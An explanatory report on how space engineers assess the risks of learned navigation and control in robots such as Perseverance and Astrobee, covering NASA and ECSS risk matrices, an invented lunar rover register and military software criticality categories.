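# Risk assessment methods for machine-learned autonomy in space robotics

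## Learned navigation in space robots and how it can go wrong

Space robots are machines that move around or handle objects beyond Earth, such as the rovers on Mars and the small free-flying robots inside the International Space Station. Much of their software follows rules that engineers wrote by hand, but a growing share consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A typical example is a neural network that is trained on thousands of labelled photographs of Martian ground and then labels new ones.

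Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong with a system, how likely each event is and how bad it would be, so that a project team can decide what to fix and what to accept. Space agencies developed their methods for hardware and hand-written code, where engineers can usually trace a failure to a specific part or line, but failures in a learned component often can't be traced this way.

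### From camera image to wheel command

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, offers a real drive to follow. Planners on Earth pick a chain of waypoints and send them to the rover. Between waypoints the rover drives itself, using software called AutoNav. Its cameras photograph the ground while it rolls, and AutoNav turns the pictures into a three-dimensional map of obstacles, processing 600,000 measurement points with every look where NASA's first Mars rover used 20. AutoNav has evaluated the terrain for more than 90 percent of the 45 kilometres that Perseverance had covered by October 2026, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). (JPL is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built and runs the rover.)

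Meanwhile, visual odometry tracks rocks and other features from one image to the next to estimate how far the rover has moved and how much its wheels have slipped. According to SciTechDaily, the software then blends short curved paths, called drive arcs, and selects a safe and efficient route. The rover drives, takes new pictures and repeats the cycle.

Small errors in visual odometry add up over a long drive, and the position estimate can be wrong by as much as 35 metres. The rover may then stop early because its software cannot rule out dangerous ground nearby. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) describes a remedy that Perseverance has had since February 2026. An algorithm matches a panorama from the rover's cameras to onboard orbital maps and finds the rover's position to within about 25 centimetres in about two minutes.

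NASA JPL mentions no trained model in its accounts of AutoNav or this map matching. A learned component could still be used at any of four steps in the drive.

| Step | What the step must produce | What a learned component can do there | What an error looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain recognition | A map of where the wheels can go | Label each pixel as sand, bedrock or rock | Soft sand carries the label "bedrock" |
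| Position estimation | The robot's place and heading | Estimate both from camera images | The robot is 20 metres from its estimated position |
| Route choice | Waypoints or a path | Propose waypoints from images and slope data | The path crosses a boulder field |
| Motion control | Wheel speeds, or forces and torques | Turn the gap between actual and desired position into commands | The robot overshoots or slides sideways |

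Each step uses the previous step's output, so an early error can pass through later software even when that software works correctly. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Space Robot Operations*, a review of the field, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the work of space robots in general into a similar loop of understanding the task and surroundings, perceiving the robot's state, planning, and acting. They also found that researchers usually evaluate perception, planning, control and recovery from failure separately, and that no common benchmark covers the whole loop. Good scores for the separate parts therefore don't show how the parts behave together.

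### Autonomy without learning: the On Board Planner

A lot of software called AI does not use machine learning, and the difference matters for risk. On 5 October 2023, the Perseverance mission handed control of the rover's activities to On Board Planner. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) calls this planner AI software, but it works by search and hand-written rules.

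Operators send up a list of activities and constraints. For each activity, the planner takes the permitted time ranges and removes any times ruled out by resource limits or dependencies on other activities. It then places the activity in a good remaining slot and moves to the next. Engineers at NASA JPL call this a greedy algorithm because it does not look ahead and never moves an activity it has already placed. It can miss a schedule that a fuller search would find, but it needs far less computing.

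The planner runs again when the rover wakes, when an activity fails, or when one ends early or late. Much of the benefit comes from managing heat and power better. Motors and instruments must be warm before use. Operators on Earth can only predict the temperature, so they tend to order more heating than the rover needs, whereas software on the rover can use the measured temperature.

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that before flight, the engineers derived a formula for how much computation the planner needs, whose fastest-growing term increases with the cube of the number of activities. They also showed that every part of the algorithm has a bound, which proved that the planner always finishes. They replaced one numerical routine with a table because the table guaranteed an answer in constant time. They left out a feature that would have predicted the length of each planning run,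 since the gain did not justify the extra code and testing.

By 25 September 2025 the planner had executed 384 plans over 656 sols (Martian days), and no anomaly had forced the mission to return to its old way of working. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports a gain in science productivity of more than 10 percent. The team relied on tests to show that the schedules were good, because a proof that a program finishes does not show this. Many of the tests were adapted from plans that had already run on Mars. When such a planner produces an odd schedule, an engineer can replay the search and find the rule responsible, which is not quite possible with a model made of a few million trained weights.

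### What has flown

*Learning in Orbit* (Lupu, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of learned components in orbit back to Earth Observing-1, a NASA satellite launched in 2000, which used a statistical classifier to pick out images of scientific interest. In 2020 the small satellite Phi-Sat-1 used a neural network to detect clouds, so that it could send down only the useful pictures. Most of the missions the paper lists use learned components to analyse images, where a mistake means losing a picture. Lupu and colleagues went further by training a network aboard a small satellite and using its output to point the spacecraft at the Moon.

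NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives in December 2025, of 210 and 246 metres, for which Anthropic's Claude models, running on Earth, chose the waypoints. The models used orbital images and slope data to identify features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then generated a continuous path. Engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending them. Two successful drives under that much checking show that the arrangement can work, but provide very little evidence about how often the models would propose a bad route.

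Learned terrain recognition has more results on Earth. Luna, Field and Kay (2025), in *AI-Enabled Capabilities to Facilitate Next-Generation Rover Surface Operations*, built a detector that finds rocks up to about 20 metres away, compared with two or three metres for conventional short-range stereo vision. At 0.7 metres per second, this gives a rover about 29 seconds to react instead of three or four. The detector reached 95 percent reliability in trials in the Bardenas desert in Spain, but its training set included 300 images from that same desert, so the trial was an easy test of how it would handle unfamiliar ground.

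Luna and colleagues' terrain classifiers performed poorly on large rocks, the class a rover most needs to identify correctly. Overall pixel accuracy ranged from 87 to 99 percent depending on the network, but large rocks are rare, so errors on them have little effect on that figure. The overlap between predicted and true large-rock areas was only 22 percent of the two areas combined, and extra synthetic training images raised it to 24 percent. Luna and colleagues place their systems at level 4 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, well short of flight.

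Huang and colleagues counted 52 relevant studies from 2020 to August 2026, and most of the effort went into learning actions and control. In low-level control, researchers mainly use learning to correct or tune a classical controller and seldom to replace it.

### The Astrobee experiment

On 27 May 2025, a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory replaced the controller on an Astrobee robot for about seven minutes with one produced by reinforcement learning. Astrobee is a cube-shaped NASA robot, about 30 centimetres on a side, that moves through the space station on electric fans. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good behaviour. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, believe this was the first time reinforcement learning had controlled a free-flying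 robot in space.

The trained controller, called a policy, computed a force and a torque from the robot's errors in position and orientation and its linear and angular velocity. During training in simulation, the reward rose when the robot came closer to its target pose and fell when it moved fast. The team trained many simulated robots in parallel, varying their targets and, in some runs, their mass, so that the policy would also work in conditions that differed from those in training. The policy relied on Astrobee's existing software to estimate the robot's position and used no camera images itself.

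After tests in two simulators, the team ran the policy on a real Astrobee floating on air bearings over a granite table. The robot moved 0.3 metres as commanded, with some sideways drift that stayed within the limits for success. In orbit, it undocked, rotated 20 degrees each way and moved half a metre in a straight line. Its first attempt to dock failed. An onboard check detected that the position error had passed its threshold and switched control to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded.

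The team could not determine the cause of the failure from its data. Chapin and colleagues suspect an error in the position estimate, which the station's own movement may have disrupted. If they are right, the learned policy received a bad input and did not itself fail. The check caught the problem by monitoring the robot's position error, which required no insight into the policy. However, the check presumably relied on the same position estimate, so it could have missed an estimation fault that made the tracking look good.

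The policy was also less accurate than the standard controller in simulation and on the ground. It appeared less accurate in flight too, although the team compared a real flight with an idealised simulation of the standard controller. One failure in two docking attempts is too little data to estimate how often docking would fail, since a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1 to 99 percent. Mathematical proof cannot yet take the place of more trials. Kenneth Stewart, one of the researchers, told GovCIO Media's *NRL Demonstrates First Reinforcement Learning Robot Control in Space* that there is no good way to prove such algorithms correct, which spacecraft projects usually require of control software.

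### Why the same error costs more in space

People on Earth cannot steer a Mars rover in real time. Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres away, so a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes each way. If a rover sends a picture of a danger ahead and keeps moving at 4.2 centimetres per second, roughly the average speed that Luna and colleagues give for current Mars rovers, it will travel 63 metres before the earliest possible reply arrives.

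Nobody can reach a stuck rover to free it. Most spacecraft are never repaired after launch, and a planetary mission often consists of a single vehicle. A rover team may lose the whole mission to the first serious error, so it cannot use accidents to find out how often they happen, whereas a carmaker can learn from a minor crash and update its fleet.

Huang and colleagues note that data from real missions is scarce, especially data on failures. Developers therefore train largely on simulations and on data from sites that resemble the Moon or Mars. The shortage also limits risk assessment, which relies on the same mission data.

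Finally, space robots must use either slow computers that resist radiation or faster ones that are more easily damaged by it. Perseverance's main flight computer has a radiation-hardened processor that runs at 200 megahertz with 256 megabytes of memory, according to Lupu and colleagues. The map-matching algorithm runs on a commercial smartphone processor, more than 100 times faster, which the rover originally carried to communicate with its helicopter. In testing, engineers repeatedly found a position error of one millimetre and traced it to about 25 damaged bits of memory. They isolated those bits and now run the algorithm several times, with a main computer checking that the results match.

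Running on slow hardware also means changing the learned component itself. Luna and colleagues compressed their networks to use 75 percent less memory, and they kept a little over 85 percent of the original accuracy. Desktop tests of the full-size network therefore don't test the version that would fly.

### The vocabulary of risk

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, damage or loss of the mission, such as a patch of soft sand across a rover's route. A failure occurs when a component does not do its job, as when a terrain classifier labels that sand as bedrock. Neither does any damage if the rover takes another route, but the rover gets stuck if the wrong label leads it to drive into the sand.

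Likelihood is how probable an unwanted event is over a stated period or activity. The period matters because small risks accumulate. If a rover has the same independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting stuck on each drive, its chance of getting stuck at least once in 500 drives is about 39 percent. Consequence, which some engineers call severity or impact, is how bad the event would be, ranging from the loss of an afternoon to the loss of the rover.

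The operational domain is the range of conditions in which a component is meant to work, such as lighting, slope and terrain type. For example, the Perseverance team parks the rover by mid-afternoon when its route leads toward the Sun, because glare affects its navigation cameras. Luna and colleagues found that their vision systems lost 15 to 25 percent of their performance in extreme lighting, and that models trained on Mars data lost 10 to 15 percent on terrain that resembles the Moon.

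### Four sources of failure

Drift occurs when the data a model receives comes to differ over time from the data it was trained on. For example, dust might build up on a rover's camera over several months until a classifier trained on clean images starts to confuse sand with rock.

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose to make a model err, unlike drift, which can happen without anyone causing it. For example, an intruder in the ground network could change a few pixels of an orbital image so that a route-planning model treats a boulder field as smooth ground.

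Other faults arise between programs that each work correctly. A robot's programs exchange messages through software called middleware, such as the widely used open-source robotics framework Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2). A middleware fault can lose, delay or corrupt a message. If a correct obstacle map arrives two seconds late, the rover steers by the old one until then.

A decision is opaque when operators cannot reconstruct the reasons for it. A rover might stop in front of ground that looks flat because a network has rated it impassable. The team on Earth would then have to override the network or give up the route without knowing whether the network had detected a buried hollow or misread a shadow.

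## Filling in a likelihood-and-consequence matrix

A learned component can fail in more ways than a project team has time to fix, so the team must decide which to address first. Space agencies usually do this with a risk matrix, a grid that assigns a risk level to each combination of likelihood and consequence ranks. The team records the results in a risk register, which lists each risk with its score, owner and mitigations.

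NASA uses the same method for late deliveries, cracked circuit boards and faulty programs. Its *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) breaks every risk into a scenario that leads from a cause to a loss of performance, its likelihood, and its consequence. To fill in a matrix, the team writes down the scenario, ranks its likelihood and consequence, and reads the risk level off the matrix. The team then chooses a mitigation, scores the residual risk (the risk that remains after mitigation), and reviews the entry as the project continues.

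### Writing the risk statement

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center prescribes a fixed form of risk statement for the first step in the agency's *Risk Management* (2012). The statement gives a fact, something that might happen because of it, and the result for the mission, in that order. For a lunar rover, it might read: "Given that the rock detector learned from images with the Sun high in the sky, there is a possibility that it will miss rocks in long shadows, resulting in wheel damage and the loss of three survey sites."

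In *Guideline for Performing Risk Assessments*, Leitner (2024) explains that the first half of the statement determines the likelihood and the second half determines the consequence. Each statement should contain only one consequence, because two consequences usually need different ranks and mitigations.

The consequence rank also depends on who keeps the register. In one of Leitner's examples, a failed transistor would disable an infrared detector. The team that built the infrared instrument would lose all its data, so it gives the failure a consequence rank of 5. The mission would lose only part of its data and might give the same failure a rank of 3. Similarly, the developers of a rock detector could record a total failure where the rover team records a few days of slow driving.

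### Choosing a likelihood rank

Goddard has separate likelihood scales for safety, technical, and cost or schedule risks, so the team must first decide which kind of risk it has. Leitner defines a safety risk as possible harm to people or to property outside the project. A rover breakdown on the Moon is a technical risk, even if it destroys the rover. A part failure during testing on Earth is usually a cost or schedule risk, since the team can replace the part.

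The table below shows Goddard's three scales beside two others. The first comes from NASA's Ames Research Center, in *Risk Management Process Requirements* (2018). The second, in the last column, is a NASA scale that *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) compares with the US military's.

| Rank | Goddard, safety | Goddard, technical | Goddard, cost and schedule | Ames, all except human safety | NASA scale in Hobbs and colleagues |
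|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 10% | over 50% | over 75% | over 50% | over 80% |
| 4 | 1–10% | 25–50% | 50–75% | 33–50% | 60–80% |
| 3 | 0.1–1% | 15–25% | 25–50% | 10–33% | 40–60% |
| 2 | 0.001–0.1% | 2–15% | 10–25% | 1–10% | 20–40% |
| 1 | 0.0001–0.001% | 0.1–2% | 2–10% | up to 1% | up to 20% |

A 30 percent chance of failure could get any rank from 2 to 5, depending on the column, so a rank means little without its scale. The Goddard and Ames documents have both passed their printed expiry dates, but Leitner's 2024 handbook still relies on the Goddard scale.

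The safety column is far stricter than the others. Leitner gives the example of smoke alarms at Goddard with a circuit flaw that could set them on fire. One percent of the affected alarms would fail over seven years, up to 400 offices had one, and replacing them all would take a month. Leitner put the chance that a burning alarm would endanger someone at one half. The likelihood of serious injury during that month is then 0.01 × 1/7 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 400, or about 2.4 percent, which is rank 4 on the safety scale but would be rank 1 on the cost scale. The safety rank of 4, combined with a consequence of 4, called for emergency action.

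Goddard also sets a minimum likelihood for risks that must be formally managed. Leitner calls a risk noncredible if its likelihood is below the bottom of rank 1, which is one in a thousand for technical risks. A project does not have to manage such a risk formally, but it may still deserve study if the estimate is very uncertain.

Leitner recommends statistical methods wherever possible, such as using failure records from similar parts. A new rock detector has no such records from the Moon, so its rank will rest partly on judgement. Engineers often have no credible failure probability for software, which is why some standards grade it by consequence alone. Leitner advises against raising a doubtful rank to be safe, because managers assign money and staff according to the ranks, and an inflated risk can draw both away from a more dangerous one.

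### Choosing a consequence rank

For technical risks, NASA's Goddard scale measures consequence against the mission's goals for full success and its goals for minimum success. The Ames scale uses the percentage of the success criteria that the mission would lose.

| Rank | Goddard, technical | Ames, mission success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Minimum success is out of reach | over 15% lost |
| 4 | Major impact on full success; minimum success is still achievable | 10–15% lost |
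| 3 | Moderate impact on full success; minimum success is achievable with margin | 5–10% lost |
| 2 | Minor impact on full success | 2–5% lost |
| 1 | No impact on full success | up to 2% lost |

The same outcome can score differently on the two scales. A rover that completes only 80 percent of its goals has a consequence of 5 on the Ames scale but might get a 3 on the Goddard scale if its minimum goals were modest.

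### Reading off the level

The team then finds the cell where the two ranks meet. NASA's Ames matrix sorts its 25 cells as follows.

| Likelihood | Consequence 1 | Consequence 2 | Consequence 3 | Consequence 4 | Consequence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Low | Medium | High | High | High |
| 4 | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| 3 | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| 2 | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
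| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Ames built this matrix by calculating risk as likelihood × consequence, using the underlying quantities instead of the ranks. Outside human safety, both quantities can be fractions, so a 10 percent chance of losing 10 percent of the success criteria gives a risk of 0.01. Ames treats values below 0.01 as low and values above 0.05 as high, and gives each cell near a boundary the level of the curve that crosses it.

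For human safety, Ames used different thresholds and then moved three cells from low to medium, because NASA gives extra weight to events that are unlikely but severe. Both calculations produce the same matrix, in which likelihood 1 with consequence 5 is a medium risk and likelihood 5 with consequence 1 is a low one. Both pairs multiply to 5, so a team that only multiplied the ranks would score them equally and could put its risks in the wrong order.

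Goddard describes its own matrix as a qualitative tool for reporting to managers and tells teams to use it alongside more rigorous analysis.

### Mitigating, rescoring and reviewing

NASA has Goddard teams first consider doing nothing about a risk. If that is unacceptable, they can lower its likelihood or consequence, study it further, watch it and act if a defined trigger occurs, or accept it with written reasons. At Ames, a mitigation plan must include its cost, the ranks the team expects afterwards, and a way to check that the measures worked.

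Goddard projects also use the likelihood rank to budget for risks that could cost money. They multiply the estimated cost by 20 percent at rank 2, 40 percent at rank 3 and 60 percent at rank 4, and count the result against their reserves. At rank 5, they set aside the full amount. For example, a rank 3 risk that would cost $2 million takes up $800,000 of the reserves.

In one of Leitner's cases, a project scored a residual risk that it could not remove. A Goddard mission used 300 high-voltage optocouplers, which pass a signal between two circuits as light. Earlier missions had used about ten at a time, usually at one to three kilovolts, but this one ran them at six kilovolts and more. The parts failed repeatedly in testing. A redesign fixed the first faults, but the new parts developed others.

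More than a year before launch, the project recognised that it lacked the time and money to replace every suspect part. It tested the assembled boxes hard to expose weak parts and reduced the electrical stress in operation. The most pessimistic combined result of three reliability assessments was an 87 percent chance of success. The 13 percent chance of failure is likelihood 2 on the technical scale, and serious damage to the science goals is consequence 4. The mission launched with this risk still on record, and after more than a year in space no optocoupler had failed. This is weak evidence that the estimate was right, since a mission with a 13 percent chance of failure will usually succeed.

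Projects must also revisit the risk register. Goddard projects reassess each accepted risk every six months in case the assumptions behind it have changed. They can close an entry only by showing that the risk is gone, has become negligible or is now covered by another entry.

### The European risk index

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) sets common rules for European space projects. Its July 2008 standard, *Risk management* (ECSS-M-ST-80C), defines a risk index as a score that combines the likelihood of a scenario with the severity of its consequence. NASA's matrix uses the same idea, but ECSS has each project set its own scales at the start, along with rules for what to do at each level. The standard's example uses five categories and three colours (red, yellow and green), but projects may use more or fewer.

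The Goddard approach makes it easier to compare two projects, because their ranks come from the same table. ECSS lets a project fit the scale to its mission, but comparing two European risk indices then requires reading both projects' policies. The difference is smaller in practice, because Ames lets its teams change any of its values except those for human safety, and JPL also lets projects adapt their definitions.

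ECSS divides risk management into four steps. A project sets its policy and plan, identifies and assesses its risks, decides what to do about them, and then monitors and formally accepts the risks that remain. It repeats the last three steps throughout its life. It must also judge its overall risk, including how individual risks affect one another. A mission can be dangerous even when each risk in its register is rated low. NASA's *Understanding Risk* (2024) similarly distinguishes individual from aggregate risk.

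The European ECSS rules count a risk as unresolved if the team cannot verify that its mitigation worked, and unresolved risks go to a higher level of management. This is especially demanding for learned components. Suppose a team retrains its rock detector to cope with long shadows but has no labelled images of long shadows on the Moon. The retraining may well have reduced the risk, but the team cannot lower the score because it cannot verify the reduction.

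### How risk tolerance changes what a team accepts

Teams that score a risk identically can still make different decisions about it, because their rules for accepting risk differ. At Ames, a project accepts low risks by default and must mitigate medium and high ones unless its risk board issues a waiver. A waiver for a high risk needs approval from a more senior council. Projects at Ames can also change the default, for example by mitigating only high risks. Goddard considers moderate risks generally acceptable if a management council agrees, and high risks generally unacceptable.

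NASA sorts missions into classes by how much risk they may take. Class A has the lowest tolerance and includes the Hubble and James Webb space telescopes, whose failure would damage national science priorities. Even so, NASA (2023) notes that some of these missions launch with many low and medium risks, because they are too complex for the team to resolve every anomaly within its budget and schedule. Leitner points out that the heavy testing on Class A projects lowers technical risk but raises the risk of delays and overspending.

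The managers of a cheap rover built to test a learned rock detector could reasonably accept a medium risk of losing a few survey sites, since the developers would still learn something from a failure. They would probably refuse the same risk if the rover carried the only instrument that scientists could use to answer a major question. ECSS similarly allows a programme that develops new technology to accept a high probability of rising costs.

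Risk tolerance can also differ between operators of the same vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues suggest giving autonomous software several modes with different safety buffers, so operators can choose how cautious it is. Whatever the tolerance, NASA requires one named person, not a committee, to answer for each decision to accept a risk.

### The LLMSat risk table

Published risk tables for learned components in spacecraft are rare. *LLMSat* (Maranto, 2024), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Toronto, includes one for a spacecraft agent built on a large language model. The model plans the mission's operations and calls functions in conventional flight software, which checks the commands before carrying them out. Maranto tested the design in Kerbal Space Program, a spaceflight simulation game, on an imagined mission to Saturn's moon Enceladus.

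The table covers six risks. Maranto rates the likelihood and severity of each from 1 to 4 and multiplies the two to get a score, called the consequence in the thesis. Four of the six risks appear here.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Proposed mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent loses coherence over a long mission and gives commands that do not fit its objectives | 4 | 4 | 16 | Retrieve relevant records for the agent at the right time; give it a task planner |
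| The agent's commands put the spacecraft in an unsafe state | 3 | 4 | 12 | Train it in detailed simulations; let several agents vote; check commands in lower-level software |
| The agent learns in flight by changing its own weights and behaves in unexpected ways | 2 | 3 | 6 | Freeze the weights before launch; let it learn only through its prompts |
| Radiation flips a bit in the model's processor | 4 | 1 | 4 | Store extra copies of the parameters or use error-correcting code |

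The other two risks, wasting fuel and misreading the mission's objectives, also score 12. To limit the fuel risk, Maranto proposes blocking any plan that would exhaust the supply unless mission control approves it.

Maranto states that the ranks rest on the author's best judgement. They have no probability ranges or time period, so another engineer could not check whether a 3 should have been a 2. The simulations give some support to the top entry, since the agent's planning got worse as missions became more complex. However, the ranks describe the language models of 2024, and Maranto expected better models to change the assessment soon.

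The table is more useful as a list of hazards and remedies than as a measurement. Three of its six risks tie at 12, so a team cannot use the scores to decide which of those to work on first. Maranto also does not rescore the risks after mitigation, and the proposed measures probably differ widely in effectiveness. Approval from mission control would stop a wasteful plan if someone notices the problem. A vote among several agents helps only if they make different mistakes, and copies of the same model may well agree on the same bad command.

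### An invented register for a lunar rover

The following register and all its probabilities are invented. It concerns an uncrewed lunar rover that uses a learned rock detector to avoid obstacles. The rover is to visit twelve survey sites, and reaching six counts as minimum mission success.

Likelihood is the probability of the scenario over the whole mission. Rank 5 is above 0.1, rank 4 is 0.01 to 0.1, rank 3 is 0.001 to 0.01, rank 2 is 0.000001 to 0.001, and rank 1 is below 0.000001. The University of Hawaii's *Managing Risks* teaches these ranges to students who design small satellites. The rover loses no sites at consequence 1, one site at consequence 2, two or three at consequence 3, and four to six at consequence 4. At consequence 5, it loses more than six and misses the minimum. The levels come from the Ames matrix.

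| Risk | Scenario | Probability | Likelihood | Consequence | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Dust builds up on the camera, the detector misses rocks, and a damaged wheel costs three sites | 0.03 | 4 | 3 | Medium |
| Adversarial input | An intruder alters an orbital map that the detector uses, and the rover gets stuck for weeks and loses five sites | under 0.000001 | 1 | 4 | Low |
| Middleware fault | An obstacle map arrives late, and the rover hits a rock and loses five sites | 0.005 | 3 | 4 | Medium |
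| Unexplained stop or detour | Operators cannot tell why the rover stopped or turned aside, and the delay costs one site | 0.05 | 4 | 2 | Medium |

The team then chooses one measure to reduce each risk and scores the risk that would remain. The middleware fault now takes two rows, because the measure chosen for it can fail.

| Risk | Measure | What the measure lowers | Before (likelihood, consequence) | After | Residual level |
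|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Test the detector on newly labelled images each month and retrain it when errors rise | Likelihood, to 0.006 | 4, 3 | 3, 3 | Medium |
| Adversarial input | Sign map files digitally and reject any file that fails the check | Likelihood, but the rank is already the lowest | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | Low |
| Middleware fault, rover stops | Stop the rover when its obstacle map is more than half a second old | Consequence, to one lost site | 3, 4 | 3, 2 | Low |
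| Middleware fault, stop fails | The same | Likelihood, to 0.00005 | 3, 4 | 2, 4 | Medium |
| Unexplained stop or detour | Send the images and rock map behind each decision, so that operators can resume quickly | Consequence, to no lost sites | 4, 2 | 4, 1 | Low |

If the team had scored only the case where the rover stops safely, the middleware fault would have dropped to low. But the stop might fail one time in a hundred, which leaves a probability of 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.00005 that the rover still hits the rock. When one concern leads to two pairs of ranks, Leitner suggests keeping the pair with the higher product, here 2 and 4, so the risk stays medium. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the two failures are independent. If an overloaded computer delays both the map and the check on its age, the real probability could be close to the original 0.005.

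The adversarial entry's rank of 1 implies that the team knows the chance of a successful attack is below one in a million, but it has no records to support this. For deliberate attacks, NASA recommends a conditional likelihood, which here would mean assuming that someone attempts the attack and estimating the chance that it succeeds. If an intruder who reached the map files had a one-in-five chance of getting the rover stuck, the conditional rank would be 5 and the level high. If signatures cut that chance to one in 2,000, the rank would fall to 2 and the level to medium. The ordinary score doesn't show this improvement, so it would help to record both.

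The ratings also depend heavily on the choice of scale. The rover's risks are technical ones by Goddard's definition, but the register's ranges are close to those that Goddard and Ames use for safety. On Goddard's technical scale, or Ames's ordinary one, drift and unexplained stops would both start at likelihood 2, and the middleware fault at 1. The same Ames matrix would then show only one medium risk, drift, instead of three. The register's stricter ranges do help this team, because they separate a probability of 0.005 from one of 0.00005, while Ames's ordinary scale puts both in rank 1.

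Drift remains a medium risk after mitigation. At Ames the team would need a waiver or a second measure, such as driving more slowly when dust is visible on the lens, though this could mean losing a survey site. Retraining also adds a risk, because a detector that improves on dusty images may get worse on clean ones. The team should score the entry again after every retraining, and whenever the monthly tests suggest that the estimate of 0.006 was too optimistic.

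## Failure mode analysis and software criticality categories

The team in the invented lunar register started with four risks it already knew. On a real project, engineers must find hazards before they can rank them. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists hazard analysis as the first step of a safety assessment. Engineers often use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they list the ways a component can fail and trace each failure's effects through the system. They also grade each piece of software by the damage it could do, and the grade determines how strictly they must develop and check it.

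### Why the grades leave out failure probability

Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails by running a thousand identical valves and counting the failures. They learn much less from running a thousand copies of a program, because the copies don't wear out and all contain the same flaws, so they fail on the same inputs. How often the program fails depends on how often the mission produces one of those inputs, which may be unknown before launch.

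The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, is the military's standard for handling hazards. It describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out estimating it from historical data because most software serves only one application. Military projects instead grade software by the severity of the worst accident and by how much control the software has over the hardware. A team can usually work out both from the design.

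Carmakers use a similar method. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates the hazards of neural networks in self-driving cars by severity, exposure (how often the car is in the situation) and controllability. If the network responds too late to brake, the hazard gets the worst controllability rating because the driver has no time to take over. None of these ratings measures how likely the network is to make a mistake.

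A learned component has a measured error rate, which hand-written code usually lacks. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses this rate as the failure probability of a network that detects signs. This probability is the long-run share of wrong answers the network would give on random images from its input space.

Using a detector's test error rate as its failure probability treats each miss as a random event. Suppose a rock detector misses 1 percent of rocks in test images and gets ten looks at each rock as the rover approaches. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the same rock ten times is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. But if all the misses come from unusual rocks that the detector never recognizes, the chance stays at 1 percent. The test rate also applies only if the mission's images resemble the test images.

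### The US military's software control categories

MIL-STD-882E has five software control categories. The descriptions below summarise the 2012 text, and the rover examples are invented.

| Category | Name | What the software does | Rover example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no assured way to detect a fault and intervene in time | A rock detector and route planner steer the wheels unchecked |
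| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, but an independent safeguard has time to act; or displays a warning that an operator must act on at once | A separate obstacle check can stop the wheels |
| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards for each hazard | The rover moves only after operators approve the route, and two separate checks can stop it |
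| 4 | Influential | Informs operators' decisions, but they need not act to avoid an accident | Terrain labels help operators choose between safe routes |
| 5 | No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information | A classifier sorts science photographs |

The team then combines the category with the severity of the worst accident to get a software criticality index from 1, the strictest, to 5. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, critical if it could cost between $1 million and $10 million, marginal if it could cost between $100,000 and $1 million, and negligible if it would cost less.

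| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the team must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 it can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 it can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires none of this work.

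This grid sets the minimum work a team must do before it can assess the software's contribution to risk. The Department of Defense states that the grid is not itself an assessment of risk, although it looks like a risk matrix. If the team leaves out work required at index 1, it must record a high risk, and the program manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of that risk. Omissions at indices 2, 3 and 4 count as serious, medium and low risks, respectively.

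Code analysis is much less useful for a neural network than for ordinary software. A rock detector's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the detector's behaviour depends on its trained weights. A team could complete every task at index 1 and still know little about which rocks the detector misses.

The department issued Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E in September 2023. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), listed this version as the most current in June 2026, and GlobalSpec's history of the standard showed no later version as of September 2026. According to AcqNotes, a guide to defence acquisition, teams must assess hazards from autonomy and artificial intelligence as part of the ordinary safety process.

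A larger revision may follow. In a Pentagon briefing titled *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. At the time, the group might have recommended either a new edition, 882F, or replacing the standard with a non-government one.

### The European handbook and its four categories

European space projects can use ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, 2024), which contains optional guidance and supporting material for the binding ECSS standards. ECSS published it because ECSS software quality requirements suit deterministic algorithms, not learning systems. Space agencies have no finished standard for qualifying learned components, so each project has to define its own.

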